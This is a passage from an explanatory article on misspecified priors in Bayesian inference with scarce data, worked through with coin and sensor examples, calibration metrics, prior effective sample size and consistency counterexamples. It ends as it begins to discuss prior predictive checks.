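# Misspecified priors in Bayesian inference with scarce data, and generalised variational inference

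## Priors, posteriors and calibrated uncertainty

In Bayesian inference, an analyst describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. The analyst supplies a prior, the distribution held before seeing the data, and a likelihood, which links the unknown quantity to the observations. The revised distribution is called the posterior. The choice of prior usually makes little difference when data are plentiful, but it can almost entirely determine the posterior when data are scarce. If the prior is then a poor one, which statisticians call misspecified, the posterior probabilities are wrong as well.

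The problem is acute in machine learning, where a Bayesian neural network needs a prior over thousands or millions of weights about which nobody has a considered opinion. Researchers have tried better priors and tempering, which changes how strongly the likelihood or the whole posterior counts. A more radical proposal, generalised variational inference, replaces the penalty for moving the posterior away from the prior.

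### Bayes' rule and a coin

Write θ for the unknown parameter and y for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data y if the parameter equals θ. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after accounting for the data. The denominator p(y), often called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it serves here only to make the posterior add up to one.

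In a simplified example, a coin's unknown probability of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Most coins are close to fair, so the prior assigns probability 0.8 to the middle value and 0.1 to each of the others. Three tosses come up heads, heads, tails.

| Bias θ | Prior | Likelihood of heads, heads, tails | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.028 |
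| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1000 | 0.862 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.0128 | 0.110 |

The products sum to 0.116, which is p(y), and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. The likelihoods need not sum to one, since each is computed under a different hypothesis about the coin. A bias of 0.8 fits the data slightly better than a bias of 0.5, but the fair coin still has most of the posterior probability because three tosses are too little evidence to outweigh a strong prior.

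Usually the analyst wants a forecast and has no interest in θ for its own sake. The predictive distribution supplies it by averaging the forecast for a new observation ỹ over the posterior:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

For the coin, the integral is a sum, 0.2 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.862 + 0.8 × 0.110, so the probability of heads on the fourth toss is about 0.52.

Real coins can have any bias between 0 and 1. If the prior is uniform over that range, then after h heads in n tosses the predictive probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. The uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail, so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or 0.667, a little below the observed 0.7.

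### Uncertainty about the bias, and noise in the toss

After ten tosses of a coin, the eleventh is uncertain because we don't know the coin's bias exactly and because even a coin of known bias lands unpredictably. More tosses reduce only the uncertainty about the bias.

Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0 makes this exact. The variance of the next toss is the variance of θ under the posterior plus the posterior average of θ(1 − θ), which is the variance of a single toss when the bias is known. Starting from the even prior:

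| Tosses | Heads | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior standard deviation of θ | Variance from not knowing θ | Variance from the toss itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.0171 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.0021 | 0.209 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.210 |

The fifth column shrinks almost to zero, while the last settles at 0.7 × 0.3. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, applies the same split to groups of neural networks. The average of the networks' predicted variances measures the noise, and the variance of their mean predictions measures the uncertainty about the model. Researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the reducible part epistemic uncertainty.

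Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the inputs. A physicist who filmed each throw and measured its spin could presumably predict some of the variation recorded as noise in the table.

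The shrinking column also depends on the likelihood being correct. If no value of θ makes the model match the process behind the data (say, because each toss depends on the last), the posterior still narrows, but around a value that does not describe that process. A misspecified prior, by contrast, is mostly a problem in small samples. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally do not correct a wrong likelihood.

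### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is how often intervals with a stated probability contain the true value. If a forecaster issues 200 intervals for tomorrow's temperature, each labelled 90 per cent, about 180 should contain the temperature that occurs. If only 150 do, coverage is 75 per cent and the intervals are too narrow.

A posterior also yields intervals. For seven heads in ten tosses and the even prior, the central 95 per cent interval for the bias runs from 0.39 to 0.89. Such intervals have 95 per cent coverage if the prior matches the process that generates the parameters, but only then. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) illustrates calibration under the same condition with a simulation that repeatedly draws a bias from the prior and tosses a coin with that bias. Among the 104,309 coins that produced exactly three heads, the true biases averaged 0.427, which approximates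 the posterior mean for three heads.

Even then, the 95 per cent coverage is an average over coins drawn from the prior. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.999. With ten tosses and the even prior, the upper limit of a central 95 per cent interval is at most 0.998, even when all ten tosses are heads, so its coverage for this coin is zero. Coverage is above 95 per cent for some other coins, which keeps the average over the prior at 95 per cent.

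Statisticians use the averaged property to test their software. In simulation-based calibration checking, the starting point of *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), an analyst draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, fits the model, and records the posterior probability below the true value. If the computation is exact, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) applies the same reasoning to predictions and shows how departures from an even spread reveal biased or overconfident estimates. The check can detect faulty computation but not a bad prior, because the true values are drawn from the prior under test.

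Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions and cannot be judged from a single one.

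### Two scores

The negative log likelihood (NLL) of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, averaged or summed over cases. Lower is better. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105, one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.693, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.605, so NLL penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.7 scores 0.611 on average, and one who always gives it 0.5 scores 0.693. One who always gives it 0.9 scores 0.765, which is worse than giving 0.5 with no knowledge of the coin. Only the true distribution attains the lowest expected score.

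For a continuous quantity, the log score is the negative log of the probability density instead of the probability. A Gaussian forecast whose mean is off by 3 units scores 5.42 if its standard deviation is 1, and 2.52 if its standard deviation is 3.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

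Now leave every answer as it is and change only the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.662 |
| 0.69 on all 100 answers | 69% | 0 | 0.619 |
| 0.75 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 69% | 0 | 0.607 |

The middle row shows what Valdenegro-Toro calls cheating calibration. A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error, but it can't be used to tell good answers from bad. NLL differs between the last two rows because it also rewards forecasts that distinguish easy cases from hard ones. In practice, ECE also depends on the number of bins, and there is no best number to choose.

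### How accuracy and calibration come apart

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, so it is the same throughout the table. Accuracy and calibration can also vary separately in neural networks on real data. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

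They attribute this overconfidence to training, which reduces NLL on the training data. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce NLL further only by pushing its probabilities towards 1. The extra confidence carries over to new images, where it is not always justified. In one run, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network was overfitting to NLL.

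Calibration also improved with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. When training seeks the single most probable set of weights, this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the result is an early hint that the strength of a prior is connected to the quality of the predicted probabilities. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so accurate networks need not be overconfident.

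### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight. In principle, this distribution is the posterior given by Bayes' rule with the weights as θ. To make a prediction, the analyst runs the network several times, each time with weights drawn from the posterior, and averages the outputs. If three draws give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.6, and the spread shows how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

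The prior matters more here than random starting values do in ordinary training. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a prior constrains the weights throughout training, whereas starting values only set where the weights begin and leave them free to move anywhere.

The exact posterior cannot be computed for any neural network of useful size, because p(y) is an integral over all possible weight settings. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution converges to the posterior, but they are very slow. Variational inference instead uses optimisation to choose the best distribution from a restricted family. A common family gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of quantities to learn and ignores any dependence between weights. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with computationally intensive reference samples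 show that less intensive approximations often differ substantially from the true posterior. A Bayesian neural network may therefore perform poorly because of a bad prior, a bad likelihood or a bad approximation, and its test score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### When the prior decides

Valdenegro-Toro gives an example in which the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior, as it should. A traveller feels ill and takes a SARS-CoV-2 test that is correct 80 per cent of the time, and the result is positive. If 0.1 per cent of the population is infected, Bayes' rule puts the probability of infection at only 0.4 per cent. This figure is meaningful because the prior is a known infection rate. If the rate were 10 per cent, the same result would give a probability of 31 per cent, and the single test result could not show which rate was right.

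The textbook reading of Bayes' rule assumes that the prior exactly encodes the analyst's beliefs. Jewson notes that it almost never does, because a prior density specifies infinitely many probabilities and nobody has time to consider them all. Analysts often choose a standard Gaussian prior for the weights of a neural network for convenience, and they may have no beliefs about those weights to encode. If the prior is wrong and data are scarce, it is unclear what the posterior probabilities mean.

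## What makes a prior wrong, and how it outweighs a small sample

Statisticians call a prior misspecified for several reasons, and a prior can be faulty in one respect and sound in another. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) sets the most demanding standard, under which a prior is correctly specified if it exactly encodes the best available judgement about the parameter, using everything the modeller knows. A prior that departs from the modeller's beliefs fails this standard regardless of the true value. An engineer who thinks a sensor reads about 2 units too high, but accepts a prior centred on 0 because the software offers it, has a misspecified prior even if the sensor turns out to be accurate.

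A prior can also state exactly what the engineer believes and still give very little probability to the region around the true value. Enough data will correct this, but the amount needed can be very large.

The problem is worse if the prior gives that region no probability at all. Suppose the true value is 2 and the prior spreads its probability evenly between −1 and 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is zero wherever the prior is zero, and no amount of data can give values above 1 any probability. After 1,000 observations with noise variance 1 and an average of 2, 95 per cent of the posterior lies between 0.997 and 1. More data concentrate the posterior further on the wrong value. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) study failures of this kind in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*. They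 distinguish these failures from the small perturbations of a prior considered in older work on sensitivity analysis, and reserve the term "severely misspecified" for extreme cases, including priors whose posteriors never converge to the truth.

Other priors are defaults, chosen for convenience and not meant to express a belief. They may be close to the truth or far from it. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that such a prior instead acts as a regulariser, which keeps the fit from following the data too closely. Default priors for neural network weights are of this type.

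A prior is misspecified if it fails to express the best available judgement or gives too little probability to the parameter values that describe the data well, and a default prior can do both.

### Five readings against a confident prior

An engineer wants to know a sensor's offset θ, the amount by which it reads too high. She points it at a reference object and takes five readings, each equal to θ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. According to the data sheet, offsets for this model centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and she uses that as her prior. This unit was knocked in shipping, and its offset is 2. The five readings happen to average 2.

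With a normal prior and normal noise, Bayes' rule reduces to adding precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision 1/0.04 = 25 and each reading has precision 1, so the posterior has precision 25 + 5 = 30. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by precision:

(25 × 0 + 5 × 2) / 30 = 0.33.

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√30, or 0.18. The central 95 per cent interval for the offset runs from −0.02 to 0.69. The true value lies 1.67 above the posterior mean, about 9 posterior standard deviations.

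The prior also makes forecasts worse, though less so. The predictive distribution for the next reading has mean 0.33 and variance 1 + 1/30, so its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.66 to 2.33. Actual readings from this sensor centre on 2, so about 63 per cent of them fall inside the interval and nearly all the others lie above it.

The posterior variance, 1/(25 + n), depends on the number of readings and not on their values, so it does not reflect the conflict between the prior and the data. Five readings averaging 2 give a posterior as narrow as five readings averaging 0. The engineer would have to check separately whether an average of 2 is surprising under her prior.

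How many readings would put this right? If n readings average 2, the posterior mean is 2n/(25 + n), which falls short of the truth by

2 − 2n/(25 + n) = 50/(25 + n).

Dividing this bias by the posterior standard deviation, 1/√(25 + n), gives 50/√(25 + n). This ratio goes to zero slowly as n grows, because the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√n. The ratio falls to 1 at n = 2,475.

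| Readings | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Bias ÷ standard deviation | New readings inside the 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.183 | 9.1 | 63% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.141 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.089 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 475 | 1.90 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 2,475 | 1.98 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 95% |

The last two columns recover at very different speeds. The uncertainty in a forecast of the next reading comes mostly from noise, which the model specifies correctly, so an error of 0.4 in the offset hardly affects the forecast. After 100 readings the forecasts look nearly calibrated, but the true offset is still 4.5 standard deviations from the posterior mean, an error that testing only the forecasts can miss. Even at 2,475 readings, the 95 per cent interval for the offset would contain the true value in only about 83 per cent of repeated experiments.

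The prior's confidence causes more error than its location. All the priors in the next table are centred on 0, two units from the true value, and the engineer has the same five readings.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Bias ÷ posterior standard deviation | Readings needed to bring that ratio down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 9.1 | 2,475 |
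| 0.1 | 0.10 | 19.5 | 39,900 |

If n₀ is the prior's precision and Δ is the distance between its centre and the truth, in noise standard deviations, the number of readings in the last column is Δ²n₀² − n₀. This number grows with the square of the precision, so halving the prior's standard deviation multiplies the data needed by about sixteen.

### What a prior is worth

The 25 in these formulas is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that carry as much information as the prior. The prior pulls on the estimate exactly as 25 earlier readings averaging 0 would. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) list the standard cases in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. If the noise variance is s², a normal prior with variance s²/n₀ is equivalent to n₀ observations. A beta prior with parameters a and b, the usual choice for a coin's bias, is equivalent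 to a + b tosses, so the uniform prior, with a = b = 1, acts like one extra head and one extra tail.

Outside these cases, the count depends on the method used. Neuenschwander and colleagues consider a Student-t prior, a bell shape with heavier tails than the normal, with four degrees of freedom and scale 1, for data with noise variance 100. A method based on the prior's variance gives 50 observations, and one based on how sharply the prior curves at its centre gives 125. They propose averaging the curvature over the whole prior, which gives 71. They prove that with their method, unlike the rival methods, the effective sample size expected after N planned observations is the prior's plus N.

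The number matters to medical researchers because a prior built from old data can replace some of the patients in a new trial. In one trial described by Neuenschwander and colleagues, investigators gave the drug secukinumab to 24 patients with a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine and a placebo to only 6, and drew the remaining information about placebo from eight earlier trials. The resulting prior counts as fewer patients than those trials enrolled, because response to placebo varies from trial to trial. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on such designs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. According to Xtalks, in *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the guidance recommends that sponsors quantify the prior's influence, for example as an equivalent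 number of patients.

The count measures a prior's strength but not the direction in which it pulls the estimate. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) separates how much information a prior contains from how it affects inference from the data in hand, and proposes measures that use the actual observations. If the sensor's data sheet had put the offset at 2, again with a standard deviation of 0.2, the prior would still be worth 25 readings, but it would pull the estimate towards 2.

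| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Typical error of the posterior mean over repeated experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.183 | 1.67 |
| Centred on 2, standard deviation 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.183 | 0.07 |
| Nearly flat | 2.00 | 0.447 | 0.45 |

Compared with using five readings alone, adding a prior centred on the truth cuts the root mean square error to a sixth, while the same prior moved two units to the left nearly quadruples it. Without the correctly centred prior, the engineer would need 30 readings to reach the same posterior standard deviation. The case for using an informative prior when data are scarce therefore depends entirely on the prior being roughly right.

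### Could an honest prior be wrong?

Some Bayesians would say nothing went wrong in the engineer's analysis. Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage held that probabilities are degrees of belief and that there is no objective probability model for them to match. If the engineer really was almost certain that the offset was near 0, she should now expect it to be 0.33. Only someone who knew the true offset could object to that estimate, and the engineer did not know it.

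Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, accept much of this. (Diaconis counted himself a subjectivist, while Freedman had been a Bayesian of the older kind, who thinks there is a true parameter to find.) They write that a statistician who really has a sharp prior should use it, and they take this to be common ground. But they argue that statisticians rarely have one. An analyst typically knows the rough size of a quantity, finds that many distributions fit that knowledge, and picks one for mathematical convenience.

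Details of the prior that the analyst never considered can then determine the answer. In the sensor example, the prior's density at 2 is e⁻⁵⁰ times its density at 0, or about 2 parts in 10²². No engineer has an opinion that precise about damaged sensors. Suppose she allows for damage by moving one ten-thousandth of her prior probability to an offset of 2. After the five readings, that offset has 31 per cent of the posterior probability. If she moves one thousandth instead, it has 82 per cent. She would probably have accepted any of these three priors as a fair statement of her beliefs, yet they lead to very different conclusions.

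Diaconis and Freedman show that the sensitivity of the posterior to a small change in the prior is at most the maximum likelihood of the data divided by the likelihood averaged over the prior. This ratio is about 4,560 for the sensor, but would have been 1.1 if the readings had averaged 0. The prior's fine detail therefore matters most when the data disagree with the prior.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes a strict subjectivist who would never alter a prior merely to make it behave better. Faced with an absurd posterior, the subjectivist concludes that the true prior, which may still be taking shape, differs from the one on paper. This preserves that principle, but the computer still used the prior on paper, which was wrong in the sense that Knoblauch and colleagues define.

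Coverage also matters to people who do not share the engineer's beliefs. A colleague who sets a tolerance from the engineer's interval of −0.02 to 0.69 wants it to contain the offset, and the engineer's sincerity about her beliefs does not make that more likely.

### Wide defaults are not always weak

A very wide prior is a safe choice for the sensor because it avoids the harm done by a narrow prior in the wrong place. It may not be safe for other models, where its effect can be drastic when the sample is small.

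Smid and Winter (2020), in *Dangers of the Defaults*, review the problem for structural equation models, which psychologists use to relate questionnaire answers to traits that nobody observes directly. In the popular program Mplus, the default prior for a mean or a regression coefficient is normal with a variance of 10¹⁰. It puts about a third of its probability on values beyond 100,000 in either direction, even if the quantity is the average score on a test marked from 0 to 100. With small samples, such defaults can lead to extremely inaccurate estimates, especially for variances. Other programs use much narrower defaults, so the choice of software can change a study's results. Smid and Winter report that researchers often assume default priors let the data determine the conclusions. They add that defaults can suit even small samples if all the values they cover are plausible.

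A prior that is vague on one scale can be strongly informative on another. Suppose an analyst models a success rate through its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and gives the log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. This prior puts 96 per cent of its probability on success rates below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent (log-odds beyond ±4.6). After three failures in a row, the posterior probability that the success rate is below 1 per cent is about 97 per cent. With a uniform prior on the rate itself, it would be 4 per cent.

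### Many parameters, few observations

Whether a sample is small depends on the model. Smid and Winter suggest dividing the number of observations by the number of unknown parameters, and treat a ratio of 2 as very small. A model with three hidden traits and fifteen questions has 48 unknown parameters, so even a survey of 100 people is very small by this measure.

The sensor example shows one reason. An engineer who takes five readings from each of 100 sensors has 500 readings. She also has 100 priors, each with the weight of 25 readings, for a total of 2,500. If she tests another hundred sensors the same way, she gets more readings, but the ratio stays at one to five because each new sensor also adds a prior. More data reduces the influence of the priors only if the number of unknowns doesn't grow in proportion.

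Small biases also accumulate, so a prior that looks harmless for each parameter can be badly wrong about their combined effect. Suppose the posterior mean of each of 100 parameters is too low by half a posterior standard deviation, which is barely noticeable for any one parameter. If the parameters are independent and have equal posterior standard deviations, a forecast that adds them is too low by 50 of those standard deviations, while its own standard deviation is only √100 = 10 times as large as each parameter's. The forecast is therefore too low by 5 of its own standard deviations.

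When parameters outnumber observations, the data do not constrain some combinations of the parameters. In a linear regression with 10,000 weights and 500 examples, the weights can change in at least 9,500 independent directions without altering the fit to any example, so the likelihood is flat along those directions. If the weights have independent normal priors with equal variances, the posterior along those directions is exactly the prior. A forecast for an unusual input may depend heavily on those directions.

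Bayesian neural networks combine these difficulties, and their usual standard normal priors do not represent anyone's beliefs. Knoblauch and colleagues attribute the use of these priors partly to computation, because priors that treat every weight as independent are much easier to handle. They argue that with few data, when users most need reliable uncertainty, the wrong information in such a prior often outweighs the information in the data. The argument is plausible, but establishing it for networks requires experiments on networks rather than the sensor example, because a network's prior over weights affects predictions only through a complicated function.

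A prior's effective sample size also becomes harder to state. *What is your Prior Worth? (2026)* examines Gaussian graphical models, which describe which variables remain related once the others are held fixed. The standard prior for these models has a parameter ν that enters the formulas exactly like a number of observations. But the prior may not be worth ν observations, because the information it carries about each relationship depends on the other relationships and on the structure of the graph.

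### Too sure, and not sure enough

The sensor posterior is overconfident, but a bad prior can also make an analyst too cautious.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but an analyst is firmly convinced that coins are fair. The analyst's prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 50, which carries as much weight as 100 tosses. After ten tosses produce nine heads, the posterior mean of the bias is (50 + 9)/110, or 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.047. The analyst is overconfident about the bias, since the true value lies more than 7 standard deviations from the posterior mean, but underconfident about the next toss, giving heads a probability of 54 per cent when it comes up 90 per cent of the time.

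Underconfidence can also come from a prior on the noise. In the sensor example, suppose the engineer now knows the offset is 2 but not the noise variance. Her prior for the variance is worth 25 readings and centres on about 4, but the true variance is 1. After five readings with an average squared deviation of 1, her estimate is (25 × 4 + 5 × 1)/30 = 3.5. Her 95 per cent interval for the next reading extends 3.8 units either side of 2 and contains more than 99.9 per cent of actual readings. A safety margin based on this interval would be about twice as large as necessary.

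Even a prior centred on the true value can produce intervals that are too wide. With the prior centred on 2, the engineer's posterior standard deviation is 0.18, but the posterior mean typically misses the true offset by only 0.07, so her 95 per cent interval almost always contains it. As with the coins earlier, coverage is right only on average over the prior and is too high for values near the prior's centre.

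No single correction can therefore fix the uncertainty under every wrong prior. Widening the posterior helps the engineer with the knocked sensor but hurts the one who overestimates the noise.

### What more data cure

Defenders of Bayesian inference have traditionally answered worries about the prior by arguing that data eventually overwhelm it. Theorems support this for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. If the likelihood is correct and the prior density is positive at the true value, then under standard conditions the posterior concentrates around the truth, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Statisticians call a posterior that concentrates around the truth consistent.

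The Bernstein–von Mises theorem also describes the posterior's shape. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The variance of this distribution is the same as the variance of the estimate over repeated samples, and the limit does not depend on the prior. Bayesian 95 per cent intervals then contain the true value in approximately 95 per cent of repeated samples, whatever that value is. This is a much stronger property than being correct on average over the prior.

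The theorem needs a correct likelihood. Suppose the sensor's noise variance is really 4, the engineer's model sets it to 1, and her prior is nearly flat. Her posterior standard deviation for the offset is 1/√n, but the standard deviation of the sample mean is 2/√n. Her 95 per cent intervals contain the true offset 67 per cent of the time, whether she has five readings or five million. As Jewson explains, the posterior under a wrong likelihood still approaches a normal distribution, but its spread no longer matches the sampling variation of the estimate, so its intervals lose their stated coverage.

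A wrong likelihood can also move the posterior's centre. If one reading in twenty is a recording error that comes out at 20, the average converges to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9, and the posterior concentrates there. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, though it might correct a bad prior.

The theorems help only analysts who can collect enough data, though. Knoblauch and colleagues object that researchers use them as an excuse to neglect the prior. In practice n is fixed and the analyst computes one posterior. For any fixed n, a bad enough prior can make the posterior as wrong as one likes, even if the likelihood is perfect. In the second table for the sensor, reducing the prior standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the number of readings needed from 2,475 to 39,900, and an analyst cannot determine from the theorems whether a given study has enough.

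The theorem is also hard to apply to neural networks because it assumes that the data can identify a single true parameter value. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function, so no single setting is the true one.

### When data never overwhelm the prior

With infinitely many parameters, even unlimited data may not correct a wrong prior. Such models have ordinary uses. To estimate a distribution without assuming that it is normal or has any other fixed shape, an analyst needs a prior over all distributions.

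Joseph Doob published a theorem in 1949 showing that if any method can find the truth in the long run, the posterior does so too, for all parameter values except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman explained why this may be little comfort. The theorem is completely satisfactory if nature draws the parameter from the prior. But if the parameter is fixed and unknown, and the prior is a convenient device for calculating estimates, the analyst needs to know which values belong to the exceptional set, because its probability of zero comes from the prior and is no more reliable than the prior.

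For a coin, the posterior converges on the true bias whenever the prior gives positive probability to every interval around it. Freedman showed that the analogous condition is not enough for a die with infinitely many faces. His prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but the posterior converges with certainty on a different one. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits (2016)* recounts that some statisticians objected because he chose the prior knowing the true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman summed up the usual Bayesian reaction as a protest that nobody would use a prior like that.

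They answered with an example whose prior practising Bayesians had recommended. The task is to estimate the centre θ of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, where each observation is θ plus a random error. The prior for θ is a standard normal. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet process, a common prior over distributions, which produces random distributions that vary around a chosen base. The base here is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

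Any distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so under this prior some observations should be exactly equal, which never happens with measurements from a continuous distribution. For certain true error distributions, the posterior mean then ends up close to the answer obtained by assuming the errors are Cauchy. That calculation weights each candidate centre θ by the product of 1/(1 + (X − θ)²) over all observations X.

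In a simple case, the true centre is 0 and each observation is +2 or −2 with equal chance. At θ = 0 the weight shrinks by a factor of 5 with each observation, but at θ = ±√3 it shrinks on average by a factor of only 4. After 100 observations, each of those two wrong values has about (5/4)¹⁰⁰, or 5 billion, times the weight of the right one. A centre near one cluster fits better than one in the empty space between them because the Cauchy model's heavy tails allow the other cluster to be treated as outliers.

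The estimate is near +1.73 or −1.73, depending on which cluster has more observations. Each surplus observation at +2 multiplies the odds in favour of +1.73 by about 14. Which cluster is larger keeps changing as observations accumulate, so the estimate swings between the two values and never settles near 0. Diaconis and Freedman prove that the same happens for a smooth error density with three peaks, the tallest at 0. The sample mean and the sample median both converge to the right answer on these data. The Bayes estimate does too if the true density has a single peak and falls away on both sides, so the failure requires a particular combination of prior and true density.

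*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a more recent case of the mistake, which Linero encountered while reviewing another researcher's work. The analyst had a guess H at the data's distribution and wanted the data to determine how much weight to give it. In a Dirichlet process prior, a number α sets that weight and acts as an effective prior sample size. With N observations, the posterior centres on a mixture that gives weight α/(α + N) to H and the rest to the observed data. Putting a prior on α seems a cautious way to express uncertainty about how much weight H deserves.

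It fails because the sample contains no ties. When α is small, the model produces many repeated values, so a continuous sample without repeats is evidence for a large α, and this evidence strengthens as the sample grows. Suppose the prior on α is exponential with mean 1, which seems a modest choice. Solving the equation that Linero derives shows that α then grows to about 0.47N, where N is the sample size. Since α is the prior's effective sample size, the prior keeps its influence as data accumulate, and the posterior converges to a mixture that gives the wrong guess H a weight of 32 per cent. If the prior on α has the heavier tail of a Cauchy distribution, the posterior converges to H itself, and the data have no influence in the limit. If its tail is as light as that of a normal distribution, the posterior converges to the truth.

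These three priors on α differ only in how fast they fall towards zero at large values, which few analysts would think to consider. All three give positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one, so this condition is not enough. Linero cites a stronger condition, due to Lorraine Schwartz, that is sufficient. The prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. No Dirichlet process prior meets this condition for continuous data, because the divergence from a continuous distribution to a discrete one is infinite.

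Flat priors do not avoid this problem either. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a prior that is a mixture of ever larger regression models. If the prior within each model is a standard normal, the estimates converge to the true function, whatever it is. If that prior is flat, the estimates are usually inconsistent.

Subjectivists might dismiss this problem because they don't believe there is a true distribution for the posterior to miss. Diaconis and Freedman therefore restate consistency without referring to one. Under mild conditions, a prior is consistent if and only if any other Bayesian, whatever their own prior, is sure that the two of them will come to agree in their forecasts as data accumulate. An inconsistent prior could leave its owner in permanent disagreement with a colleague who has seen the same evidence.

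These results concern infinite samples, so they bear only indirectly on a sample of five readings or five hundred. Diaconis and Freedman thought that the same swings would appear in large finite samples when there are many parameters, but they offered this as an opinion and left the finite-sample problem for later work. They stated more firmly that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". A neural network has a finite number of weights, so none of these counterexamples applies to it directly. But the theorems about large samples also help little when the network has far more weights than training examples.

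## Checking the prior and replacing it within Bayes' rule

An analyst who suspects that a prior is misspecified can keep Bayes' rule, test the prior, and replace it with a better one if it fails. The tests compare the prior's predictions with something the analyst trusts more, either general knowledge of the subject or the data.

### What the prior predicts

A prior and a likelihood together forecast the data before anyone collects them. This forecast, the prior predictive distribution, averages the likelihood over the prior:

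p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

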